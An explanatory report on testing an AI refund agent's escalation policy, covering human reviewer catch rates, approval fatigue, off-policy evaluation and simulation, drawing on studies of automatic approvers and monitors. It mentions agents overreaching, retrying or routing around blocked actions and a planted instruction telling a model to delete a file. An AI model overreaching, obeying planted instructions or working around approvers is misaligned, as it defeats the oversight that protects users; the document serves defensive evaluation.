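Recall gives the same weight to a $1,100 refund as to a change of account number before a $40,000 payout, because each is one high-value action. Loss-weighted recall accounts for the difference by dividing the total possible loss from the high-value actions that the policy escalates by the total possible loss from all high-value actions.

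Suppose the 120 large refunds that the draft escalates average $1,600, the 64 changes of account number put an average of $2,300 at risk, and the 16 missed parts average $900. The draft then escalates $339,200 of $353,600, so its recall is 96% by dollar amount, compared with 92% by count. If it also missed one change of account number with $40,000 pending, recall by dollar amount would drop to 86%, while recall by count would stay near 92%. Recall by dollar amount is less stable because a few large amounts can dominate it. The shop should report both figures, along with the largest single loss that the draft let through. Chatrath and colleagues also allow for a separate limit on losses, such as a maximum probability of a particular severe event. Such a limit would suit the shop's account changes better than an average.

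Costs can also help the shop choose between policies that pass. The shop could have caught all 16 split refunds by keeping the old $200 limit and adding the draft's rule for edits. That policy escalates 1,880 requests, or 20.9 a day, and meets all three pass marks on the older log. But it needs 1,300 more reviews than the draft to catch 16 more high-value actions. At $4 a review, the extra reviews cost $5,200, or $325 for each additional action caught. If reviewers stop half of the bad refunds, paying $325 to have someone check a $900 refund makes sense only if more than 72% of such refunds are wrong.

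The same comparison works with penalty points when the owners can't put a price on an error. Turan averages the penalties over all actions, so a policy's score depends on how often it makes each error and how serious that error is. The combination has 1,680 needless escalations and no misses, while the draft has 396 needless escalations and 16 misses. If a miss counts as much as 50 needless escalations, the draft is better, with 1,196 points against 1,680. If a miss counts as much as 100, the draft scores 1,996 and the combination is better. The two policies score the same when a miss counts as much as about 80 needless escalations. The owners may find it easier to say whether a miss is worse than that than to name an exact penalty.

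## What a replay leaves out about human reviewers

A replay ends at "escalate". On the older log, the draft sends 92% of the high-value actions to a person, but a bad refund costs the shop just as much if that person approves it. The share of harm that the shop stops is therefore

share of harm stopped = escalation recall × reviewer catch rate.

A replay measures only the share of harmful actions that the draft policy sends to reviewers, which is 92% here. If reviewers stop 80% of the harmful actions they see, the policy stops 73.6% of all harmful actions (0.92 × 0.80). If they stop half, it stops 46%, and if they stop 13.6%, it stops 12.5%.

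The formula assumes that the draft policy escalates harmful actions as often as other high-value ones. Most high-value actions are legitimate, such as a $1,400 refund for a returned television. Suppose 25 of the 200 high-value actions in the older log are harmful. If the draft escalates 23 of them, the formula holds. If all 16 of the actions it misses are harmful, it escalates only nine of the 25, and reviewers who catch 80% of those nine stop only 29% of the harmful actions. The panel can check this assumption by marking which high-value actions a reviewer should have refused.

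### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

The 13.6% comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

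| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. There were enough testers that chance has little effect on their rate, which has a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%.

The table also shows that requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past auto mode instead of six.

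The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain some of the decline without fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap or how many testers saw the command late.

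Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in a post that argued for using it more. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and they may have cared more about finishing the session than about protecting a stranger's files. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this experiment, and a catch rate means little without that count. So the 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a stream of prompts, but weak evidence about how well a fraud specialist at the shop would do when reviewing six refunds a day.

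A second comparison in the same post used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the testers, these users had real work at stake. But they chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

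Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, commented on the results the next day. He agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but pointed out that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about planted instructions, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

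### What approval rates show

People who see many approval requests may stop reading them, which researchers and companies call approval fatigue. Anthropic's main sign of it is that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a figure it gave as 93% in March. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

However, an approval rate doesn't show what share of harmful prompts reviewers catch. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The comparison with plans doesn't show this either, because a user can reject a safe plan for solving the wrong problem. The 39% does show that the same people are willing to say no when the question is about the work itself.

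How people avoid the prompts is better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off further prompts about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not which files the command would change, so more attention wouldn't have helped much.

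Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. The paper warns against products that learn new permissions from past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust. The same warning applies if the shop plans to raise its limit because reviewers approve nearly everything below it.

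Attackers can also exploit approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause it.

### An experiment with user-written rules

Letting people set rules in advance can spare them approval prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

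Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. In the third, participants first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

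| Arrangement | Overreach put before a person | Refused by the person | Blocked by a rule | Stopped in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on everything | 238 of 238 | 142 (60%) | none | 60% |
| Model decides first | 308 of 308 | 166 (54%) | none | 54% |
| User-written rules | 199 of 245 | 66 (33%) | 31 | 40% |

The user-written rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they trailed the first arrangement by 20.1 percentage points and the second by 14.5, though only the first gap remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average, but participants didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

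The main reason is that participants wrote "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. An "ask" rule defers the decision to a person when the request arrives, and participants then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Participants still felt as much in control as those in the other groups.

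A replay of these participants' policies would have shown that the rules escalated or denied 230 of the 245 overreach actions (94%), but only 40% were stopped in the end.

The experiment doesn't show why people approved more under their own rules. Those who wrote "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more open to such actions. That could account for some of the difference in refusals, though not for the lower total. Overreach also isn't necessarily harmful. All 31 participants who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many people would welcome the call. The simulated day lasted a few minutes, and nobody's money was at risk. Yan also assigned late recruits only to the group with rules, but the result was similar when those recruits were excluded.

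### Rare targets and automation bias

Psychologists have studied a related problem for two decades. In a visual search task, people decide whether an image contains a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

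Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications to examine two possible causes. People's ability to tell targets from other objects showed no reliable change, but the amount of evidence they wanted before reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, which is very large. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies reported the most extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data for inclusion. Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices.

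If this carried over to approvals, reviewers who rarely see a bad refund could still recognize one but would lean toward approving it. It may not carry over fully. A searcher scans a picture for seconds, whereas the shop's reviewer has six minutes to compare an order with a warehouse record. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, but the shop's reviewers may wait weeks to find out about a bad refund. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people began to count more borderline cases as members of the rare category. Caruso and colleagues' figures therefore make a low catch rate plausible at the shop but can't be used to predict one.

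The other worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. The shop could create the same problem by letting reviewers approve a request with one click but requiring them to fill in a five-field form to reject it.

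The strength of automation bias depends on who does the checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fit their jobs. Three studies that also used experts on such tasks did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker. This is a reason to expect the shop's own staff to do better than Anthropic's testers.

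Supervising an agent can make people more careful. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. But they paid less attention to parts of the page the agent wasn't using.

### How a stricter policy can stop less harm

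Escalating more actions raises recall but may lower the catch rate. The shop can compare the draft with a policy that combines the old $200 limit with the draft's rule for edits.

| | Draft | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests escalated in 90 days | 580 | 1,880 |
| Escalation recall | 92% | 100% |
| Harm stopped if reviewers catch 80% in either queue | 73.6% | 80% |
| Harm stopped if they catch 17% in the short queue and 5% in the long one | 15.6% | 5% |

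With a steady catch rate, the stricter policy is better. With the lower rates, it stops less than a third as much harm as the draft, although a replay would still rank it first. These rates are illustrative, because the 80% is invented and the 17% and 5% come from early and late prompts in Anthropic's coding sessions, not from refund queues. The stricter policy also sends reviewers only about 21 requests a day, far fewer than 50 prompts in one sitting.

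A smaller difference in catch rates can still change which policy stops more harm. The stricter policy stops more only if its catch rate is above 92% of the draft's. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful requests in the draft's short queue, they must catch more than 73.6% in the stricter policy's long one.

Turan simulated the same effect with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. When that number was 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the 125 coding-agent actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was escalated. An attacker could also hide one malicious action among routine ones. If the policy escalated 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 of them had a 40% chance of success. If it escalated 26%, the attack failed until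 there were about 100 routine actions. Turan stresses that the result follows from the assumed decline and that nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers.

The evidence from people is mixed. Yan's participants refused the most overreach when they decided on all 18 actions, so fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. But 18 may be too few to tire anyone. The rarity of harmful actions would probably have only a small effect by itself at the shop. If 25 actions in the log are harmful and the draft escalates 23, harmful actions make up 4% of the draft's queue and 1.3% of the stricter policy's. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, a difference of that size was associated with about a twelfth of the average shift. The shop has to test its own reviewers because this evidence doesn't show which policy is better for them.

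### Planting harmless requests

The most direct test is to place fake requests in the live queue and count how many the reviewers refuse. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez et al., 2026) describes a system that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of travelers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was fake, and those whose monthly scores are too low have to take further training.

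The shop might plant a fake request for a $1,200 refund on a camera that was never returned, from an order that doesn't exist. The software has to recognize the fake after the reviewer's decision, so that an approval never reaches the payment system. It also has to keep fakes out of the log the shop will use for its next replay. The shop should tell reviewers that fakes exist, but not when they will appear.

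One fake request a week gives 13 in 90 days. If reviewers refuse ten of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 92%. One a day gives 90, and if reviewers refuse 69 of those, the range narrows to about 67% to 84%. But daily fakes also raise the share of bad requests in the draft's queue from 4% to 17%, which may make reviewers more alert.

Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that planting fake requests would itself raise reviewers' catch rate. Their participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and one search in ten contained a T. Adding 50 fake searches, each containing a T and followed by feedback, to a block of 250 real ones raised detection in the real searches without noticeably increasing false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the fakes worked by making targets seem more common. So a catch rate measured with daily fakes holds only as long as the shop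 keeps planting them, which may be a good reason to continue.

The benefit was also largely limited to targets that resembled the fakes. If the shop plants only bad refunds, it learns little about changes of bank account number and may draw reviewers' attention away from them. Fakes also aren't always the best remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't detect more cancers than having two people read each scan. The shop could have two people review each account change; the older log contains only 64.

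### Timing reviewers on the real screen

A trial away from the live queue lets the shop control what each reviewer sees. The shop loads stored requests with known answers into a copy of its approval screen and records each decision and how long it took. The copy needs to match the real screen because the catch rate depends on what the screen shows. If it shows the amount of a refund but not whether the goods arrived, even an attentive reviewer will approve the refund for the missing camera.

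*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. Each completed six programming tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%).

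Asking people how well they did would have concealed this. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left the defect in, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the two groups of tasks. The shop should therefore score decisions and treat very short review times as a warning.

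The trial also suggests that alertness fades quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the programming tasks differed between the two positions. If the pattern is real, planting one refund request on Monday won't do much to keep reviewers alert on Tuesday.

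To measure fatigue, the shop should give each reviewer several harmful requests and randomly place each one early or late in the queue. Random placement avoids the problem in Anthropic's comparison. The test needs about 100 harmful requests in each position for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 17% to 5%. For the same chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 73.6%, the point at which the stricter policy loses its advantage, it needs about 680 in each. With a handful of reviewers, the shop can detect only a large drop in attention.

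The trial also needs plenty of good requests, so the shop can count how many the reviewers reject. The trial can't reproduce the pressures of the job. Dan Leiva, an adviser interviewed in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* (2026), argues that reviewers must be able to say no without a penalty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a reviewer shouldn't benefit when an action is approved. An employee whose bonus depends on fast refunds might reject every bad request in the trial but approve the same requests on a busy afternoon.

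### Simulating the queue

A catch rate applies only to requests that somebody reviews in time. The replay shows when each escalation occurred, so the shop can use those times in a simple simulation with a set number of reviewers, six minutes per review, and rules for breaks, absences and timeouts.

Bursts of edits matter more than the daily total. Suppose 20 edits arrive, one every three minutes, in the hour after the shop reminds customers about the month-end payout. A single reviewer who takes six minutes over each will start the last one 57 minutes after it arrived, although the day's total is well below the limit of 40. If the only reviewer is off sick, nobody reviews the edits.

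The result also depends on what the software does when an escalation times out. If 10% of the draft's escalations time out and the software lets those requests run, the share of harm stopped falls from 73.6% to 66.2%. If the software denies them instead, the share rises to 75.4%, but the shop also turns away customers who were owed money. The shop can rerun the simulation with each rule before choosing one.

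The simulation can include fatigue, but only as an assumption. On the nine busiest days in the older log, the stricter policy sends reviewers about 32 requests a day. A single reviewer would end such a day at 86% reliability with Turan's capacity of 25, but at 56% with a capacity of 10. If the choice between two policies depends on reviewer capacity, the shop needs to measure it before deciding.

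### Replaying an automatic reviewer

If a model reviews the escalated requests, the shop can measure both factors in one replay by sending those requests to the model and recording whether it allows or denies each one. Anthropic could compare auto mode with 1,053 people because it could run auto mode on the same commands.

If a model caught 89% of the harmful actions that the draft policy escalates, the policy and the model together would stop 82% of harmful actions. The 89% is Anthropic's figure for dangerous commands, and no one has shown that a model can do as well on refunds. The replay also has to count the good requests that the model denies.

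A replay can't fully predict a policy's results if a person makes the final decision. Suppose the stricter policy sends its 1,880 requests to a model that denies 89% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. If the denials are final, the shop stops 89% of the harm but wrongly refuses about 93 requests. If a reviewer can overturn them, the reviewer sees only about 115 requests in 90 days, of which about 22 are harmful. The reviewer may do well because the queue is short and harmful requests are fairly common in it. But if the reviewer upholds only 80% of the correct denials, the share of harm stopped falls to 71%, slightly below what the draft achieves with equally careful reviewers and no model.

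## What would have followed a different verdict

A replay lacks the agent's responses to the draft policy's verdicts, as well as reviewers' responses. The log records only how the agent reacted to the old policy's verdicts, so once the draft returns a different verdict, the agent's later requests may not match the recorded ones.

Engineers face the same limit when they test software on recorded conditions. *CausalSim* (2022) gives the example of testing video-streaming software on internet speeds recorded from real connections. The test is valid only if the new software wouldn't have changed those speeds, a condition the paper calls the exogenous trace assumption. The shop's recording is its list of requests, and the assumption holds in each conversation only up to the first changed verdict.

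### One conversation up to the first changed verdict

Suppose a customer writes that a $150 kettle arrived cracked, she has returned a $480 mixer, and she has changed banks. The log contains four requests from the agent.

| Recorded request | Old policy | Draft | What the log still shows under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $150 for the kettle | allow | allow | the request and its result |
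| New bank account number | allow | escalate | the request, but not its result |
| Refund of $480 for the mixer | escalate; approved after 40 minutes | allow | the verdict, if the agent makes this request |
| Message confirming both refunds | allow | allow | the verdict, if the agent makes this request |

Both policies allow the first refund, so the agent would have faced the same situation under the draft. The log is therefore a fair guide to its second request, although a language model doesn't always write the same thing twice. The draft holds that second request, so the agent wouldn't have had the successful edit that came before its later actions in the log.

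The agent might wait for the reviewer, ask the customer to come back tomorrow, or try the edit again. It might also immediately refund the mixer to the account she has closed. The draft's verdict on the recorded $480 request is correct, but nobody knows whether the agent would have made that request before the reviewer answered.

Many changed verdicts make the log less unreliable than this one does. Of the 1,300 refunds in the older log that the draft would no longer escalate, reviewers approved 1,274 and rejected 26. After an approval, the rest of the conversation is a reasonable guide to what would have happened under the draft, unless the wait itself mattered. The log is a poor guide after the 26 rejections and after the 180 edits that the draft would hold. The tester should find every request that follows one of these 206 in the same conversation and report the draft's verdicts on them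 separately. If there are 310 such requests, about 1.6% of the log might not have occurred under the draft.

### The same request under four policies

A tester can give several policies the same request and then let the agent continue separately from each verdict. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, did this with five small language models and 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each task, the model fetched content containing a planted instruction. For example, a user wanted a summary of a file, and the planted text told the model to delete the file.

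The test program recorded the model's next request once and submitted it to four access policies, restoring the original files and accounts each time. One policy did not restrict the agent. The other three allowed only the actions and resources the task needed. None could escalate a request to a person.

The models made 6,374 valid requests, of which 2,054 went beyond the task. The broad policy let 1,649 of those run, which was between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid requests depending on the model. The three narrow policies let none run. The other 405 failed even under the broad policy, for instance because the model named a calendar that didn't exist, so the narrow policies made no difference to them. One would expect the narrow policies to let none run, since the researcher had supplied the right limits for every task. The experiment shows that the software enforced those limits, but not that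 a company could write equally good ones.

The comparison of identical requests ends at a denial, after which the model got one more turn. The program sampled this turn separately under each narrow policy. About 86% of these turns were what Hagverdiyev calls safe continuations, in which the model either took a permitted action that worked or took no action. The rate ranged from about 54% for Mistral 7B to 100% for Qwen3 4B. No harmful action ran after a denial, but a model that gave up also counted as safe, and nobody checked whether the user got the right answer.

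The same model can respond to a denial in different ways. In a calendar task, all three narrow policies refused the same request. Under one policy the model repeated the request, and under the other two it asked for the correct calendar. A single continuation is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do. Models also differ too much for the shop to use a rate from elsewhere, including the one in OpenAI's illustration, where the agent continues by a safer route after four of seven denials.

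Hagverdiyev also tested whether giving every policy the same request makes the comparison more precise than drawing a new request for each policy. In simulations based on the recorded requests, the average errors of the two methods differed by less than 0.02 percentage points. The narrow policies never let a harmful request run, so their results had no shared variation for the pairing to remove. Pairing may help more in the shop's comparison, because both of its policies make mistakes.

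### Asking the agent instead of running it

Describing a situation to the agent's model and asking what it would do next would take less work, but *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the answers. Ten models first judged whether to carry out a proposed action or check with the user. The models then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to complete with simulated tools.

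All ten models asked for permission less often when they had to act. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study doesn't establish what caused the drop, because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the setting where they had to act didn't show the proposed action or mention permission.

Pochampally also compared two rates for each model: how often it chose to act when judging, and how often it made exactly the proposed tool call when acting. Across the ten models, the rates correlated at −0.735 on the 29 scenarios that allowed an exact comparison. At face value, models that chose to act more often when judging tended to make the proposed call less often when they had tools.

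Much of that result comes from the matching rule, which required every argument to be identical and rejected 411 of 1,011 calls to the right tool. Two people checked a sample and estimated that 94% and 96% of such calls did what the proposed action would have done. When Pochampally corrected the rates with their judgments, the rank correlation went from −0.758 to about −0.24, with an interval that includes zero. The study therefore gives little evidence of a negative relation between models, and none of a strongly positive one.

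Each model called the proposed tool more often in the scenarios where it had more often chosen to act in its answers, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. The shop could use such answers to decide which conversations to examine first, but not to estimate how often the agent will retry a refund.

The study also followed what happened after the user replied. When a model had stopped to ask and received a fixed "yes", it went ahead in 182 of 227 cases. In most of the other cases, the model had asked something that "yes" doesn't answer, such as when to do the task. In a separate test with 268 denials, no model took the denied action. The tasks were short and synthetic, and the denial test doesn't show what the models did instead.

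### Outcomes that nobody observed

The information missing from a replay depends on the original verdict. When a reviewer refuses a request, nobody sees what the action would have done. For example, if a reviewer rejects a $640 refund, the shop keeps the money and may never learn whether the customer was honest.

| Old policy | Draft | What the log shows | What nobody observed |
|---|---|---|---|
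| escalate, then approved | allow | the result of the refund after a wait | the result of paying at once |
| escalate, then rejected | allow | how the agent and customer took the refusal | whether the refund would have been a loss |
| allow | escalate | the result of the edit | the reviewer's decision and the effect of the delay |

Estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under another one is called off-policy evaluation. Its basic estimator, inverse propensity weighting, goes back to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. For each of n requests, let x be the request, a the logged verdict and r the result, such as the loss in dollars. Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the old policy gives that verdict, and π(a|x) the probability that the draft does. The estimated average loss under the draft is

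(1/n) × the sum of r × π(a|x) / μ(a|x) over all n requests.

If the old policy gave a verdict one time in four and the draft always gives it, each logged case with that verdict counts four times, for itself and for three similar requests that got the other verdict. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) shows that the estimate is right on average as long as the old policy had some chance of giving every verdict the draft might give. The estimate from a single log can still be far off. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback* (2018) warns of large errors when the two policies are very different, because a few cases can then account for most of the total weight.

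The shop's old policy doesn't meet the condition. Its rules are fixed, so every probability is 0 or 1. The 18,520 requests with unchanged verdicts get a weight of 1, and the other 1,480 get a weight of 0 because the draft would never give the verdict in the log. The formula adds up the losses on the unchanged requests and divides by 20,000, which in effect counts the loss on the changed ones as zero, so a draft that changed every verdict would have an estimated loss of zero.

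*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that when some verdicts never occur in the log, the policy with the best estimate can be a bad choice, however long the log is.

Fixed rules do allow one narrow comparison. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes a method that, for such rules, uses cases close to the boundary between two decisions. If a rule sends only refunds above $200 to a reviewer, refunds of $195 and $205 are probably much alike apart from the review. The difference in their losses indicates what review achieves near $200, but is weak evidence of what it would achieve for a $900 refund.

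Randomness elsewhere in the process can also help. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) deals with systems that always show the same ranking, and uses the randomness in what people click. The shop might use the differences between its reviewers by assigning escalated refunds to them at random. A lenient reviewer will then approve some refunds that a strict one would have rejected, and the shop will see how those turn out.

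### Escalating a random 2%

A more general remedy is to give every verdict some chance of occurring. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* suggests keeping each probability above a small minimum. The shop could send reviewers a random 2% of the requests that its policy would otherwise allow, most of which are routine. Each reviewed request then has a weight of 1/0.02, so it represents 50 requests.

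The old policy allowed 18,300 requests in the older log, so the sample would have added about 366 reviews, or four a day. If reviewers had found three bad requests among them, the shop would estimate 150 bad requests in total. With only three found, the 95% range runs from about 30 to 440, and the true number could be higher because reviewers miss some bad requests.

As with the panel's sample, rare types of request need a higher sampling rate. A flat 2% sample would have included about one of the 64 account number changes in the older log, whereas a random half of all edits would include about 32, each with a weight of 2.

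*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which choosing among all available actions with equal probability often produced estimates that were much too high or too low. Collecting data with the policy under test in mind greatly reduced the error. The shop should likewise concentrate its random reviews on the types of request the draft would treat differently.

To learn what happens when a $640 refund runs without review, the shop has to let some mid-sized refunds run unreviewed. A random 2% of the 1,300 mid-sized refunds is 26. If they average $500 and 1% are wrong, the shop pays out $13,000 without review and expects to lose only $130. But there is a 77% chance that none of the 26 is wrong, so the shop would need a larger share or a longer trial to measure the error rate. It shouldn't try this with changes of account number, where one mistake could cost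 $40,000.

The software should log the probability of each verdict, since the formula uses it. It should also make one random draw per conversation instead of one per request. With a new draw each time, an agent that resubmits a held refund has a 98% chance of getting it through. The weights would also multiply, so a conversation that received two verdicts with a 2% probability each would count 2,500 times. With a single draw, the shop can compare whole conversations, including what the agent and the customer did after the first verdict.

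### Customers and staff who learn the limit

People adapt to a policy too, usually over weeks. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. A customer who learns that the shop pays refunds of up to $1,000 immediately may ask for $990. An employee who wants to spare a customer the wait may suggest two refunds instead of one. The agent may do the same if the message it gets about a held refund states the limit.

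A log that predates the draft doesn't show how requests would change in response to it. If people learned to bring 30 of the 120 large refunds in the older log below $1,000, the draft would escalate 154 of the 200 high-value actions instead of 184. Its recall would fall from 92% to 77%, but replaying the older log would still give 92%.

The log may show whether people adapted to the old limit. Suppose it contains 600 refunds between $190 and $200 but only 90 between $200 and $210. Some people are probably keeping refunds below $200 on purpose, although prices such as $199 would produce a similar pattern. To check, the shop should compare the refunds with the order prices. If people do adjust the amounts, refunds just below and just above $200 are no longer alike, so comparing their losses becomes unreliable.

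The tester can also check how much the result depends on people not adapting to the limit. For example, the tester can copy the log, change every refund between $1,000 and $1,500 to $990, and rerun the replay with the panel's original labels. This gives the recall if everyone in that range adapts, but it doesn't predict how many will. The random reviews also offer some protection, because a refund below the limit may still be reviewed.

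### Running the agent on after each verdict

A simulator goes further than a replay by giving each verdict to the agent and letting it continue. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, used this method to compare automatic approvers for a coding agent's commands. Each task ran in a container, a closed-off copy of a project with no network access. When an approver blocked a command, the simulator restored the project to its earlier state and gave the agent the reason for the block. The agent could then try something else, within a limit of 60 steps.

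How much the agent did depended on the approver. On the same 682 tasks, it submitted 4,623 commands with one approver and 5,937 with another. With three other approvers in the same setup, the count fell in between. In a replay, all five would have judged the same list of commands.

The approver's verdicts also changed how the tasks ended. In a second set of 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that did its job but also deleted or overwrote a file. Without an approver, the agent caused the damage in 71.6% of the tasks and completed 17.6% safely. The researchers' approver, Caper, runs each command in the container and shows a language model the effects before deciding whether to keep them. With Caper, the agent caused damage in 7.8% of the tasks and completed 60.8% safely. In one task, Caper blocked a deployment tool that overwrote source code. The agent then read the deployment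 script and copied the files itself, a solution that a log of the run without an approver would not contain.

A stricter approver can also increase damage. A model called TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of commands across the dangerous tasks and their harmless counterparts, but it stopped the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. Damage occurred in 94.1% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% without an approver. Wu and colleagues don't explain the increase, but TS-Guard may have blocked commands that the agent would have used to inspect the tool before running it. A replay could show that TS-Guard blocks the wrong commands, but not that blocking them leads to more damage.

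Each approver ran each task only once, so some of the differences are due to chance. Another approver, Qwen3Guard, blocked nothing in the second set, so the agent was as free as it was with no approver. Yet damage occurred in 67.6% of the dangerous tasks with Qwen3Guard and 71.6% with no approver, a difference of four tasks. The gaps for Caper and TS-Guard are far larger.

The simulation also makes assumptions that would matter to the shop. The result applies to the agent model tested, and another model might respond to a block differently. The container can undo changes to files but not a payment that has reached a bank. No attacker adapted to the approvers, and no real users took part. In the first set, a run counted as a safe refusal if the agent paused to ask the user before any harm occurred, but a refund conversation would continue from there with the customer's reply.

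The shop's simulator would therefore need stand-ins for the payment system, the customer and the reviewer. For tools, *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes three options: return the recorded response, run a read-only copy of the tool, or return a prepared result such as a timeout. A recorded response works for an order lookup that the agent made at the time. If the agent looks up a different order after a changed verdict, the simulator needs a copy of the database as it stood that day. The payment stand-in should always return a prepared result, so that no money moves.

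The simulator should log which stand-in answered and what it returned. In one test by Pang and colleagues, a program compared the recorded steps of two runs to find differences that mattered. It classified all 40 tool timeouts as harmless because the record it used didn't include the state of the tool.

A language model can play the customer, but the shop has to decide how patient that customer is. If simulated customers always wait an hour for a reviewer, the simulation will understate the harm of holding every edit. The shop can run the simulation once with patient customers and once with impatient ones to see whether it would choose the same policy.

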